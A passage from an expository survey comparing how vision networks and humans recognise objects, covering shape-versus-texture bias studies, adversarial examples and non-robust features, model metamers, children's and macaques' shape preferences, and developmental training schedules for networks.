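| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| ViT | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP with a ViT | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The standard ResNet-50 kept 80 per cent of its accuracy when images lost much of their texture, but only 28 per cent when shuffling disrupted local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape. With newer training, which used many more passes through the data and stronger augmentation, ResNet-50 kept 62 per cent of its accuracy after shuffling. But EfficientNet kept only 24 per cent, despite modern training and 300 million additional images.

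People can strongly prefer shape without relying on it much. They chose the shape in nearly every conflict image, yet lost less than 4 per cent of their accuracy when a 3 × 3 shuffle disrupted the global shape, because the pieces are usually enough for them to recognise the object.

For 88 per cent of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, a ResNet-50 lost more accuracy from the 6 × 6 shuffle than from the texture filter. The exceptions included corn, zebras and stone walls. The pattern also held when the researchers accepted the network's most probable category instead of requiring a probability above 0.5. This raised the ResNet-50's score from 28 per cent to 36, still far below its result for texture.

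But shuffling also creates artificial edges where the pieces meet. To measure their effect, the researchers drew the same edges over unshuffled photographs. With an 8 × 8 grid, the standard ResNet-50 kept 54 per cent of its accuracy with the edges alone and 7 per cent with real shuffling. The edges therefore cause a good part of the loss, but not all of it.

Shuffling also breaks up surface patterns. The pieces in a 6 × 6 grid are about 37 pixels wide, so a randomly placed 33-pixel patch fits inside one piece only about 2 per cent of the time. Shuffling could therefore reduce the accuracy of even a BagNet that uses 33-pixel patches and ignores their arrangement. A large drop in accuracy does not prove that a network relies on shape.

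In another experiment, Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on different kinds of image. The networks trained on everyday photographs relied most on local shape. Colour mattered more for those trained on medical images, and those trained on satellite images relied on texture more than the other two groups did. Texture is a sensible cue for satellite images because farmland and residential areas look like repeating patterns from above. The same architecture can evidently come to rely on different cues, depending on which ones predict the labels.

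### Matching the damage

Comparing losses between cues is fair only if the alterations are equally severe. Burgert and colleagues checked their alterations with measures showing that the bilateral filter left about 52 per cent of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left about 18 per cent of the shape. These two percentages are also not on the same scale. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) show in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* that moving a picture five pixels to the side sharply lowers such shape measures without changing the object.

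They propose to match alterations by how much information about the category each one destroys. Their Semantic Degradation Index (SDI) takes four steps:

1. Divide each unaltered image into regions and describe each region with wavelets, which measure how strongly patterns of different sizes and orientations are present.
2. Find up to 15 combinations of these numbers that best separate the 16 categories.
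3. Calculate the ratio J, which is the spread between the category averages divided by the spread within the categories.
4. Alter the images, apply the same combinations and calculate J again.

The index is then

SDI = 1 − J_altered / J_clean

If J falls from 4 to 3, for example, the SDI is 0.25. Jiang and colleagues reduced texture with Gaussian blur, which averages neighbouring pixels whatever their colour. They disrupted shape with a smooth distortion that bends the picture as if it were printed on rubber and avoids the artificial edges that shuffling creates. They applied both alterations at many strengths and compared the networks' accuracy where the two had similar SDIs. All five CNNs, including a ResNet-50 and a ConvNeXt, lost more accuracy from blur than from distortion. The researchers conclude that CNNs rely more on texture than on shape under these alterations.

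Something other than the matching may have reversed the earlier result. Before matching, the researchers tested one typical strength of each alteration, and four of the five CNNs already lost more accuracy from blur than from distortion. The ResNet-50 kept 64 per cent of its accuracy with blur and 72 per cent with distortion. In the earlier experiments, a ResNet-50 kept 80 per cent under the bilateral filter. The two studies counted answers differently, but the choice of alteration probably accounts for much of the disagreement. Gaussian blur softens outlines more than a bilateral filter does, so some of the loss it causes may come from damage to shape.

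The SDI estimates how well a linear method can separate categories using wavelet measurements that the researchers chose by hand. A person or a CNN may not use the same information. If the SDI understates how much blur harms recognition, a severe blur will have the same SDI value as a mild distortion, and the networks will appear to depend on texture.

Some of the separation that an alteration destroys may also be an accident of the sample. Jiang and colleagues fitted the reference space to the same 800 images on which they measured separation, using up to 512 numbers per image. With that many numbers, a linear rule can almost always divide 800 images into two groups, even if the groups are random. Other ways of measuring separation gave broadly similar trends, but the researchers limit their conclusion to the alterations, networks, images and reference space that they used.

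Human accuracy might be a better standard for matching, since people supply the categories. In the experiments of Burgert and colleagues, people lost 2 per cent of their accuracy under the texture filter, while the standard ResNet-50 lost about 20 per cent, ten times as much. Under the 6 × 6 shuffle, people lost 24 per cent and the network 72 per cent, three times as much. By this ratio, the network is unusually dependent on texture. But the gap in percentage points is larger for local shape (49) than for texture (18), and the texture ratio is imprecise because the human loss was only 2 per cent. Neither study has settled which cue CNNs rely on more.

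The difference between network types was clearer. At the typical strengths, the five vision transformers that Jiang and colleagues tested kept about 84 per cent of their accuracy with either blur or distortion, while the CNNs averaged 68 per cent with blur and 72 per cent with distortion. The researchers also used the networks' internal responses to predict brain activity in eight people who had viewed the original photographs. Altering the networks' images made these predictions worse, but less so for the transformers. Some of the transformers had also trained on much larger datasets, so their architecture may not fully explain the difference.

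### Showing one cue alone

Kim and colleagues measured sensitivity with a new set of 6,000 images, each containing only one cue. For ten categories with a distinctive shape, such as clocks and hourglasses, they reduced the objects to white contours on black. For another ten with a distinctive texture, such as strawberries and cheetahs, they cut patches from inside the object and rearranged them. People named 99 per cent of the shapes and 87 per cent of the textures correctly. Their agreement on the textures had a kappa of 0.80, much higher than for the conflict images.

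A network scores 1 point for an image if it ranks the correct label first among all 1,000 ImageNet labels, 1/2 if it ranks it second, 1/100 if it ranks it hundredth, and so on. Its sensitivity to a cue is its average score over the images for that cue. The score for one cue does not affect the score for the other.

BagNets provide a check, because the small patches they use contain little of an outline. The version with 9-pixel patches had a shape sensitivity of 0.05 and a texture sensitivity of 0.72. A standard ResNet-50 had almost equal sensitivity to shape and texture. The researchers also tested ResNet-50s trained in other ways. The table below shows four of these and the standard one. Its first column of figures gives the shape score on the original conflict images.

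| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape score | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 22.2% | 0.563 | 0.568 |
| Newer recipe with stronger augmentation | 20.5% | 0.831 | 0.674 |
| ImageNet and Stylized-ImageNet together | 36.6% | 0.725 | 0.514 |
| SimCLR, second version | 25.3% | 0.587 | 0.430 |
| Strong adversarial training | 73.8% | 0.429 | 0.503 |

Adversarial training gave the highest shape score in the table and the lowest shape sensitivity. The newer recipe greatly increased shape sensitivity but slightly lowered the shape score. Burgert and colleagues tested a recipe from the same family, and it made a ResNet-50 much less dependent on intact local shape. Better training can therefore make a network more sensitive to shape and less reliant on it, while hardly changing its preference between shape and texture.

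Kim and colleagues also calculate a texture preference by dividing texture sensitivity by the sum of the two sensitivities. They report 0.49 for the standard ResNet-50, compared with 0.77 on the conflict images. The sensitivities they list for this network give 0.50 instead of 0.49. They consider their figure more reliable than 0.77, but no image in the new set contains conflicting cues. A value near one half means that the network recognises the two sets of images about equally well, but it could still favour texture whenever the cues conflict.

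The balance between the two sensitivities also depends on the choice of categories, because the shapes and the textures come from different objects. In the researchers' main check of their chosen set, training methods meant to encourage shape did raise the shape preference. When they used categories without a distinctive shape or texture, this effect was no longer statistically significant. The result of 0.49 therefore applies to a carefully chosen set of objects and may not hold for ImageNet as a whole.

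### Whether architecture is the cause

In *CNNs Don't See Shape*, a position paper at the machine learning conference ICML, Kayyam (2026) argues that texture bias comes from the architecture of CNNs. Convolution works on small regions, and pooling, which merges neighbouring responses, discards the exact positions that define a global shape. On this view, more data or augmentation will not solve the problem, and engineers need new designs, such as networks with feedback connections from later layers to earlier ones.

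The supporting experiment used 28 × 28 pixel images of either a square filled with stripes or a circle filled with dots. Networks trained on 5,000 of these images, without augmentation, could use shape or texture, since each always predicted the label. When Kayyam swapped the textures, the networks classified by texture. They also did better with texture alone than with shape alone, so measures of preference and sensitivity agreed. The background had no texture, which answers one objection to the original conflict test.

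But the experiment also included a fully connected network and a vision transformer, and both favoured texture too. A fully connected network has neither small filters nor pooling, so convolution cannot be the only cause. The stripes and dots may have been easier to tell apart than a tiny square and circle. The CNNs that learned to name large letters made of small ones are further evidence that convolution alone does not explain the preference for texture.

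Kayyam also tested a CNN in which only a few units could be active at once. It used shape more than the ordinary CNN did, with the same data and loss. This shows that architecture can influence which cue a network uses, but the improvement did not extend to textured versions of handwritten digits and clothing.

The strongest evidence that architecture isn't the only cause comes from experiments that keep the architecture and change the training. A ResNet-50's shape score rose sharply after training on Stylized-ImageNet, and also with the augmentations that Hermann and colleagues tested. In the child-style test, the two ResNet-50s that differed most in how often they chose shape on a white background were the one trained on labels and the one trained with DINO. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* credits its training schedule with the strongest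 use of shape reported up to 2025.

Kayyam replies that such training changes a network's behaviour but leaves the underlying mechanism intact, so the texture bias returns when the images change. *Position* adds in its abstract that apparent evidence of shape bias usually reflects local fragments of an outline. This claim is better supported than the one about texture, because scrambling silhouettes did not change the networks' answers in Baker and colleagues' experiment. It also narrows the disagreement with Burgert and colleagues, who likewise found that networks depend strongly on local structure.

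Architecture affects what a network can recognise. Among the CNNs that Kim and colleagues compared, those whose units could draw on a larger area of the image were more sensitive to shape (a correlation of 0.94), and those with a smaller area were more sensitive to texture (0.91). The networks also differed in depth and other respects, so these correlations do not show that the size of the area was the cause. BagNets are the extreme case because they are restricted to small patches of the image. An ordinary ResNet-50 is not, and its training largely determines which cue it uses.

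### Where the measures agree

None of these tests supports a fixed preference for texture in all CNNs. A ResNet-50's results on each measure change substantially with its training, although the measures do not always change together. Networks also use shape. A standard ResNet-50 often recognises objects from contours alone, and *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) found that simple classifiers could separate objects from their backgrounds using the internal responses of vision transformers. For several of the transformers, randomising the textures did not make these classifiers worse.

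The measures also all show that CNNs with standard ImageNet training handle altered images differently from people. In the original conflict images, these networks usually pick the texture's category, while people pick the shape's. The standard ResNet-50 lost more accuracy than people did under all four alterations that Burgert and colleagues tried. Newer training narrowed the gap, and a CLIP network with a ViT came close to human results on all four.

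A network can do well on these tests by using only local shape. The conflict images and the white contours preserve an object's parts as well as its overall form, and a 3 × 3 shuffle leaves large parts intact. To test whether a network uses the overall form, researchers need images that keep the parts the same and change only their arrangement.

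## Predictive patterns that people cannot see

Networks respond to patterns in photographs that people cannot see, as well as to visible features such as outlines, fur and backgrounds, which they may weight differently than people do. Much of the evidence comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to change a network's answer. For example, a network may label a photograph of a cat "deer" after such a change.

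### How tiny changes add up

An attacker can create an adversarial example by running gradient descent on the image instead of the weights. The usual method, projected gradient descent (PGD), changes the colour values in small steps that make a wrong label more probable. It keeps each value within a fixed distance of the original, often 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

Such small changes matter because there are so many of them. Suppose a linear classifier adds up the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 photograph, each between 0 and 1, with weights of +1 or −1. Raising every value with a positive weight by 1/255 and lowering every other value by the same amount increases the total by about 12, whereas choosing at random whether to raise or lower each value typically changes the total by only about 0.2.

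### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that these changes work by altering patterns that really do predict the label. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If the two classes have the labels y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful when

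E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

where E is the average over the data. It is robustly useful if it still predicts the label after the most damaging permitted change δ to each image:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but fails the second, even when γ is 0. For example, a feature that is always +1 or −1 and matches the label in 80 per cent of images has a usefulness of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If tiny changes to the images can make it wrong in another 10 per cent of them, the value falls to 0.4, but the feature is still robust. If they can make it wrong in every image, the value falls to −1 and the feature is non-robust.

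The definition of non-robust features is loose. Goh (2019) points out in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* that adding a meaningless but fragile quantity to a robust feature can produce something that meets the definition, and Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge this. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, calls the definition vacuous because every dataset has non-robust features by this standard. The case for the proposal therefore depends on experiments.

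### Training on images that look mislabelled

The main experiment has six steps:

1. Train an ordinary network on ordinary photographs.
2. Choose a target class for each training photograph. One version of the experiment chooses it at random. The other uses a fixed target for each class, such as "deer" for every cat.
3. Alter the photograph slightly until the network assigns it to the target class.
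4. Replace the correct label with the target class, so that a picture of a cat now has the label "deer".
5. Train a new network using only the altered photographs and their new labels.
6. Test the new network on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

Ilyas and colleagues ran it on CIFAR-10 and on a version of ImageNet with fewer, broader classes. The table gives the accuracy in the last step.

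| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

When the targets are random, the labels are related only to the alterations and not to the visible content, so a person could learn nothing from the training set. Yet the new network recognised 63.3 per cent of ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. The alterations must therefore have carried information about the classes that also applies to ordinary photographs.

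With fixed targets, the visible content does predict the training labels, but a network that learned from it that "pictures of cats are deer" would get every ordinary cat wrong. The new network got 43.7 per cent of the test photographs right, so it must often have used the invisible patterns instead.

In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021), researchers removed all pictures of cats from a relabelled training set. A network trained on the remaining pictures still recognised ordinary cats, although it had learned the label "cat" only from altered pictures of something else.

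The finding also holds for medical images. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, repeated the random-target experiment on five collections. On microscope images of tissue, the new network was 59.2 per cent accurate, compared with 11 per cent for guessing. They also used adversarial training, which discourages a network from using non-robust features by teaching it to classify adversarial examples correctly. Accuracy on ordinary tissue images fell from 88.6 to 76.1 per cent, which suggests that the invisible patterns had been helping. On images with blur, noise and similar corruptions, accuracy rose from 24.9 to 45.8 per cent.

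*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) suggests that people may miss these patterns because their visual acuity is limited, or because they cannot take in fine detail spread across a whole image.

### Adversarial examples without class information

Faint traces of visible patterns may explain part of the result. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, estimated that robust features in the random-target images accounted for at least 23.5 points of the 88 per cent accuracy. This explanation works less well for fixed targets, because any such traces would have to outweigh the intact picture of a different class.

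Nakkiran showed that some adversarial examples carry no usable class information. The method changes an image so that one network assigns it to the target class while ten others, trained from different random weights, still classify it correctly. Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-target experiment with the class after the image's true class in the CIFAR-10 list as the target. In the table, the "shifted label" is this next class, which a network would predict if it had learned from the visible content.

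| Method of alteration | Also works on a new network | New network gives correct label | New network gives shifted label |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's method | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |

Nakkiran found that a new network trained on examples whose alterations work on only one network learned almost nothing about the real classes. Ilyas and colleagues accept this and say they never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. The result fits their proposal that adversarial examples often work on several networks because those networks learn similar non-robust features.

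*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) reproduced both results and measured how common each kind of attack is. It compared the outputs of four other networks before and after an alteration. If these outputs shifted by less than a tenth of the usual difference between the two classes, the alteration had probably exploited a quirk of the attacked network. About 40 per cent of successful attacks on a standard ResNet-50 met this criterion when alterations were limited to 3 steps out of 255, compared with only 0.2 per cent when the limit was 8 steps. Attacks therefore mostly use patterns shared across networks when the limit leaves enough room to change those patterns.

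Ilyas and colleagues had also found that ordinary training produced a fairly robust network when the images were meant to contain only the features that an adversarially trained network uses. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment, the network classified 42.2 per cent of images correctly under attacks of up to 3 steps but only 2.0 per cent under attacks of up to 8, compared with 61.6 per cent for the adversarially trained network. It had again learned non-robust features from images meant to exclude them, so choosing the training images is evidently not enough to determine which features a network learns.

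### Whether the patterns are in the images or the network

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, argue that a truly useful feature should help with more than predicting labels. They constructed images containing mainly robust or mainly non-robust features and trained networks on them with different objectives. On images from 200 ImageNet categories, networks trained on labels reached 65 per cent of normal accuracy with non-robust features, but networks trained to remove noise reached only 14 per cent. With robust features, the figures were 88 and 86 per cent. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to a training method. However, they extracted these features from networks trained on labels, and networks trained with other objectives may learn different patterns that people cannot see.

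Another explanation for adversarial examples is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has units, so the features overlap. An ImageNet ResNet-18, for example, calculates 1,000 class scores from 512 numbers. Small activations of many features that overlap with "deer" can add up to a strong signal for that class. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) tested this in small networks where they could control the overlap. The attacks that PGD found closely matched those predicted from the overlap. As the arrangement of features became more similar across networks, the share of attacks that also worked on another network rose from 5 to 98 per cent. They regard superposition as a sufficient but not necessary cause of adversarial examples.

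*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) suggests that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. To explain the relabelling experiment, Gorton and Lewis propose that the alterations activate overlapping combinations of features that are useful for ordinary images. If so, the new network may recognise real deer partly by visible features that the alterations happened to activate. The alterations would still carry class information, but in a form that depends on how networks arrange their features. Gorton and Lewis could vary superposition directly only in small artificial networks, and their evidence from ResNet-18 is indirect.

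Evidence from unaltered photographs avoids this problem but has others. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, compared a standard ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. The standard network was right and the other wrong on 10.0 per cent of them, and the reverse was true on 4.3 per cent. Filtering out fine detail cut the standard network's accuracy on the first group from 100 to 23.7 per cent. A milder filter raised its accuracy on the second group from 0 to 31.8 per cent. The researchers conclude that non-robust features can mislead a network even in unaltered images.

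But they had chosen both groups by the networks' answers, so any change that affects borderline cases would lower accuracy in one group and raise it in the other. Cropping 2 per cent from the edges moved about a third of the photographs out of the smaller group and about as many new ones into it, which would also be expected if many were borderline cases.

### Changes that networks ignore

Networks can also fail to respond to changes that people find obvious. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, using a network that can be run backwards to turn its output into an image. The last layer has as many numbers as the image, but the classifier uses only 1,000 of them, which are the scores for the ImageNet classes. The researchers combined the scores from one photograph with the remaining numbers from another and ran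 the network backwards. The resulting image looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same probability for every class as the first photograph.

The network was about as accurate as VGG-19, and the researchers produced similar images for an ordinary ResNet. Any classifier that reduces 150,528 colour values to 1,000 scores must give some different images the same scores, but it is surprising that the researchers' images look like clear pictures of different things.

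Jacobsen and colleagues partly blame the cross-entropy loss, which stops driving a network to learn more cues once it predicts the labels well, as in gradient starvation. They added a single pixel to each handwritten digit, with its position revealing the class. A ResNet made no errors in training but misclassified 73.8 per cent of test digits without the pixel. A new loss that discouraged class information in the ignored numbers reduced the reversible network's error on such digits from 57.1 to 34.7 per cent.

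Adversarial training does not solve this problem and can make it worse. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reports that networks trained to withstand small input changes were more likely than ordinary networks to miss changes that altered the true class.

### Model metamers

In colour perception, metamers are physically different lights that look the same to people. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made the equivalent for networks. They recorded a network's internal responses to a photograph at a chosen layer. They then used gradient descent to adjust the pixels of a random noise image until it produced nearly the same responses. They kept the resulting image only if its responses matched the photograph's far more closely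 than responses to random pairs of photographs match each other, and the network gave it the same label as the photograph.

People then sorted these metamers into 16 categories. They easily recognised those matched at early layers, which closely resembled the original photographs. Their accuracy on those matched at the last layers was close to chance for all ten standard vision networks, and many of these images looked like noise. Results were similar for networks trained without labels and for networks that process speech.

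Training on Stylized-ImageNet, which greatly raises a network's shape score, did not make the metamers more recognisable, so texture bias cannot explain why they are hard to recognise. Adversarial training made them more recognisable, while training with random noise of the same size did not. Even after adversarial training, people recognised metamers from late layers less well than ordinary photographs. Among adversarially trained networks, those that resisted attacks better did not have significantly more recognisable metamers.

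Feather and colleagues also showed each network's metamers to the other networks, which generally failed to recognise those from the late layers of a standard ResNet-50. Across 219 layers from different vision networks, the metamers that other networks recognised best were also the ones that people recognised best. Much of what a network ignores is therefore peculiar to that network. People might have similar peculiarities, but researchers cannot test for them without detailed access to the brain's responses.

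### Preferences and gaps in the labels

The random-target experiment shows that networks can learn invisible patterns and that ordinary labels do not rule these patterns out. It does not show a difference in inductive bias. That would require training data that fit at least two rules, one that people would choose and another that networks choose, but the visible content in this experiment is useless for predicting the targets.

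The fixed-target experiment allows learning from either the visible content or the alterations. People would use the visible content, while networks often use the alterations. But PGD had strengthened the invisible patterns until they determined the first network's answer, so the experiment may exaggerate how much networks prefer them in ordinary photographs. The preference also depends on the type of alteration. When Nakkiran limited the overall size of the alteration instead of the change to each colour value, the new network gave the correct label 33.2 per cent of the time and the shifted label 27.3 per cent.

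Nakkiran's artificial images give clearer evidence of a bias towards fragile rules. Each was almost entirely black or almost entirely white, with slight noise, and 10 per cent had the wrong label. A simple rule based on brightness withstands large changes to the images. A ResNet-18 learned such a rule early, but after it had fitted nearly all the wrong labels, tiny changes reversed its classification of almost every test image. It could have memorised the mislabelled images and kept the robust rule for the rest. The digits with an added pixel show a similar preference, but for a shortcut that people can see.

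Metamers and Nakkiran's non-transferable examples are weaker evidence of a bias that networks share, because other networks usually respond to them differently. They show that the training data do not determine a network's answers for a vast number of unusual images, and that different networks answer differently on these images. Adversarial training settles some of these cases by adding a human judgement that the original labels do not contain, namely that images that look the same to people should receive the same label.

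## Why human perceptual categories differ, and whether the gap is closing

A network trained on ImageNet learns from over a million labelled still photographs. A child sees far fewer objects, but sees them from many sides as they move, picks some of them up, and hears adults name them. *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (2025) describes how a child's vision also sharpens and sensitivity to colour develops over the first year of life. The gap between human and network categories could come from these differences in what they see, from the training objective, from the architecture, or from the fact that a network never acts on objects or learns about depth by moving around them.

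### How children extend a new name

The "dax" test comes from an experiment that Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones published in 1988. According to Scientific American, children saw a wooden dax and then seven other toys. Some had the same shape as the dax but were larger or smaller, some had the same size but were made of cloth or sponge, and some had the same size and texture but a different shape.

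Kucker, Samuelson and colleagues, in *Reproducibility and a Unifying Explanation*, review 30 years of follow-up research on two-year-olds' preference for shape in this test. They concede that the first study's sample and statistical power fall short of today's standards, but consider the effect robust because many later experiments support it.

This preference seems to be largely learned. The number of words a child can say predicts it better than age does, and it appears around the time children start learning nouns faster. When researchers taught toddlers to attend to shape earlier than usual, the toddlers also learned nouns faster outside the laboratory. Children who start talking late do not show the same preference. Kucker and colleagues suggest that children learn the preference from their early vocabulary. Many of the first nouns that English-speaking children learn, such as "cup"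 or "chair", each refer to objects that are similar in shape, so children come to expect the same of new nouns.

If this explanation is right, the preference should vary with the language, and it does. English-speaking children who hear "a dax" look for the same shape, but if they hear "some dax" and see a substance that isn't solid, they pay more attention to the material. Japanese has different verbs for the presence of animate and inanimate things. In one experiment, Japanese-speaking children saw objects with four short pipe cleaners attached, which could pass for limbs, and heard them named in a sentence with the verb for animate things. They extended the name only to objects that matched in both shape and texture, as if the objects were animals. English-speaking children who saw the same objects went by shape.

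Training can also produce a preference for function. In *Beyond the Shape of Things*, Zuniga-Montanez, Kita and colleagues (2021) spent seven weeks teaching twelve 17-month-olds the names of objects while demonstrating what the objects were for. These infants began to apply new names to objects with the same function, as adults do. Twelve others, who saw the same objects without names or demonstrations, did not. The groups were small, but the result suggests that difficulty understanding function is not the only reason two-year-olds prefer shape.

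The dax test measures cue preference, and a child can pass it by knowing that shape matters for naming, without analysing how an object's parts fit together. *Changes in Visual Object Recognition Precede the Shape Bias* points out that the objects are usually very simple, and that the correct one matches the original's shape exactly while the others share no parts with it. According to Kucker and colleagues, young children at first recognise familiar things largely by typical parts, such as a duck's bill or a car's wheels, and learn to abstract an object's three-dimensional shape relatively late. Their early reliance on parts resembles the reliance on local shape that researchers have found in CNNs.

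Handling objects may help children make this transition. In *To Touch or Not to Touch*, Lorenz and Kucker describe attention to shape as depending on both vocabulary and opportunities to explore objects, and they tested the two together in 336 children aged 17 to 30 months. Experiments with children can rarely separate these influences, because children who know more words have usually also seen and handled more things.

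### What macaques do with the same images

Macaque monkeys have a visual system much like the human one but no language, so they can help show whether a strong shape preference comes with primate vision. Zaidi and Kar (2024), in *Revisiting shape versus texture bias in primate vision*, trained two macaques to choose between two object categories in photographs, from a set of ten. They then tested the animals on the cue-conflict images for which people had almost always chosen the shape.

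When shape and texture agreed, the macaques were right 80 to 89 per cent of the time, depending on the shape. When the two conflicted, accuracy varied widely, falling to 14 per cent for elephant shapes with the texture of chairs. Guessing would have given 50 per cent, so the texture must have misled them. Zaidi and Kar conclude that macaques use shape less consistently than people do. However, the experiment involved only two animals, and the elephant-chair images are a doubtful test of texture because they contain recognisable pieces of chair.

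*Texture bias in primate ventral visual cortex* avoids some of these problems by using new objects whose shape, texture and pose vary independently. The researchers recorded from the inferior temporal (IT) cortex, a late stage of the brain pathway primates use to recognise objects. Its cells responded to both shape and texture, but the researchers could identify texture from the responses more accurately than shape. They also used the responses to decide which of two images matched a third, much as Tartaglini and colleagues had done with networks. The IT responses grouped images by texture rather than shape, to about the same degree as networks.

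People may have a similar stage in their visual system. In *Deep Neural Networks Are Predictive of Neural Data Through Textures*, Loke, Soerensen and colleagues (2024) used networks to predict the electrical brain activity of people looking at pictures. The predictions were just as good when the networks received scrambled pictures that kept only the textures. If texture dominates at this stage in both species, the human preference for shape must arise later, when the brain uses these responses to reach a decision. *Texture bias in primate ventral visual cortex* proposes the same explanation.

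Other work with monkeys suggests that experience matters as well. In *Do monkeys see the way we do?*, monkeys found it hard to recognise a large geometric shape made of small elements, even when thin lines connected the elements. A commentary published with the study notes that people know squares and circles well, while monkeys probably do not. Monkeys can use more than texture, however. In *Visual Categorization*, three monkeys learned categories such as animate and inanimate within two or three days and applied them to kinds of object they had not seen in training. Control tests showed that they did not rely on a single cue such as colour or fur. When researchers divided the images into two groups at random, the monkeys learned slowly and generalised poorly.

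### Networks raised on a child's view

If experience creates the human preference for shape, giving a network similar experience should make it rely more on shape. The most literal way to do this is to train it on video from cameras worn on infants' heads. In the test by Tartaglini and colleagues, a CNN trained on one child's video chose shape more often than a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labels. But the two networks differed in training objective as well as in images, and a ResNet-50 trained without labels on ordinary photographs chose shape more often than either, so a high score doesn't require a child's view.

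Another problem with this approach is that a head camera records sharp images in full colour, which is not what a young infant sees. *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* therefore trains networks without labels on videos of objects and restricts sharpness, colour and continuity over time, separately and in combination.

*Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* simulates a longer period of development. The researchers collected measurements of human eyesight from birth to age 25 and used them to schedule changes to the training images. One pass through the data corresponds to two months of life. Early images are blurred, pale and missing low-contrast detail, and all three restrictions gradually ease. The networks learn ordinary labels throughout, and the test images are always sharp.

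The researchers trained a ResNet-50 under each combination of the three restrictions. The table gives the shape score on the conflict images for some of these combinations.

| What develops during training | Shape score |
|---|---|
| Nothing: sharp images throughout | 34% |
| Sharpness | 41% |
| Sharpness and colour | 44% |
| Contrast sensitivity | 73% |
| All three | 85% |

Earlier studies had mostly focused on blur, but blur alone had little effect, and contrast mattered much more. The researchers' explanation is that the high-contrast parts of an image mainly preserve an object's overall structure, while the low-contrast parts contain more of its texture. A network that starts without low-contrast detail therefore has to learn from structure first.

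The order of the images also mattered: the network chose the shape less often when the same alterations came in random rather than chronological order, particularly in the middle and later parts of training. Ordinary augmentation, which mixes altered images throughout training, would miss this part of the benefit. The preference for shape appeared at a simulated age of about 20 months, close to the age at which children develop theirs. However, the rate at which simulated months pass was one of three settings the researchers varied, which makes the match less impressive.

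The researchers also chose their main versions from this range of settings partly by shape score, so the highest scores are somewhat optimistic. The version that favoured shape most had a shape score of 90 per cent on ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million images. Another, chosen for accuracy, had a shape score of 70 per cent and was slightly more accurate on ordinary images than the network trained normally (65.0 against 63.0 per cent). A balanced schedule also raised the shape scores of eight further architectures, including vision transformers, so convolution itself probably does not keep networks from preferring shape.

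Higher shape scores may only reflect worse recognition of textures, but the researchers also tested networks on pictures in which the elements of a scene form the outline of an unrelated object. The network trained on the schedule identified the hidden shape in 36.2 per cent of these images, compared with 8.7 per cent for a standard ResNet-50 and 14.3 per cent for one trained on stylised images. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a general-purpose model from early 2025, identified 21.2 per cent. The schedule evidently improved the use of overall form, although the network still missed the shape in nearly two thirds of the images, which people find easy.

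Ecoset also helps to test whether ImageNet's detailed labels, such as its many dog breeds, cause the gap. Its 565 categories are everyday ones such as "dog" and "chair", yet a ResNet-50 trained normally on it had a shape score of only 34 per cent. Detailed labels can therefore explain only a small part of the gap.

### Recognising the whole from rearranged parts

In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) tested vision models' use of global shape with pictures made of square pieces in a 4 × 4 grid. The pieces show one animal, such as a wolf, in one arrangement and a different animal, such as an elephant, in another. The researchers made the pictures with a diffusion model, which creates an image by gradually removing noise.

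At each step of generation, the diffusion model computes a change that would make the noisy image look more like the first animal. The researchers then rearrange the image's pieces, have the model compute a change toward the second animal, and put that change back into the original order. They apply both changes together. After many steps, the same pieces form the first animal in one arrangement and the second animal in the other.

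The set contains 72 pairs drawn from nine animals. Doshi and colleagues count a pair as correct only if the network recognises both pictures:

configural shape score = pairs with both pictures correct / all pairs

A network guessing at random would get both pictures in a pair right 1/9 × 1/9 of the time, or about 1.2 per cent. A network that used only the pieces and ignored their arrangement would give both pictures the same answer, so it could classify half of all the pictures correctly and still score zero. The main advantage of this score over the older one is that a network cannot raise it by becoming worse at recognising textures.

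| Network | Training | Configural shape score |
|---|---|---|
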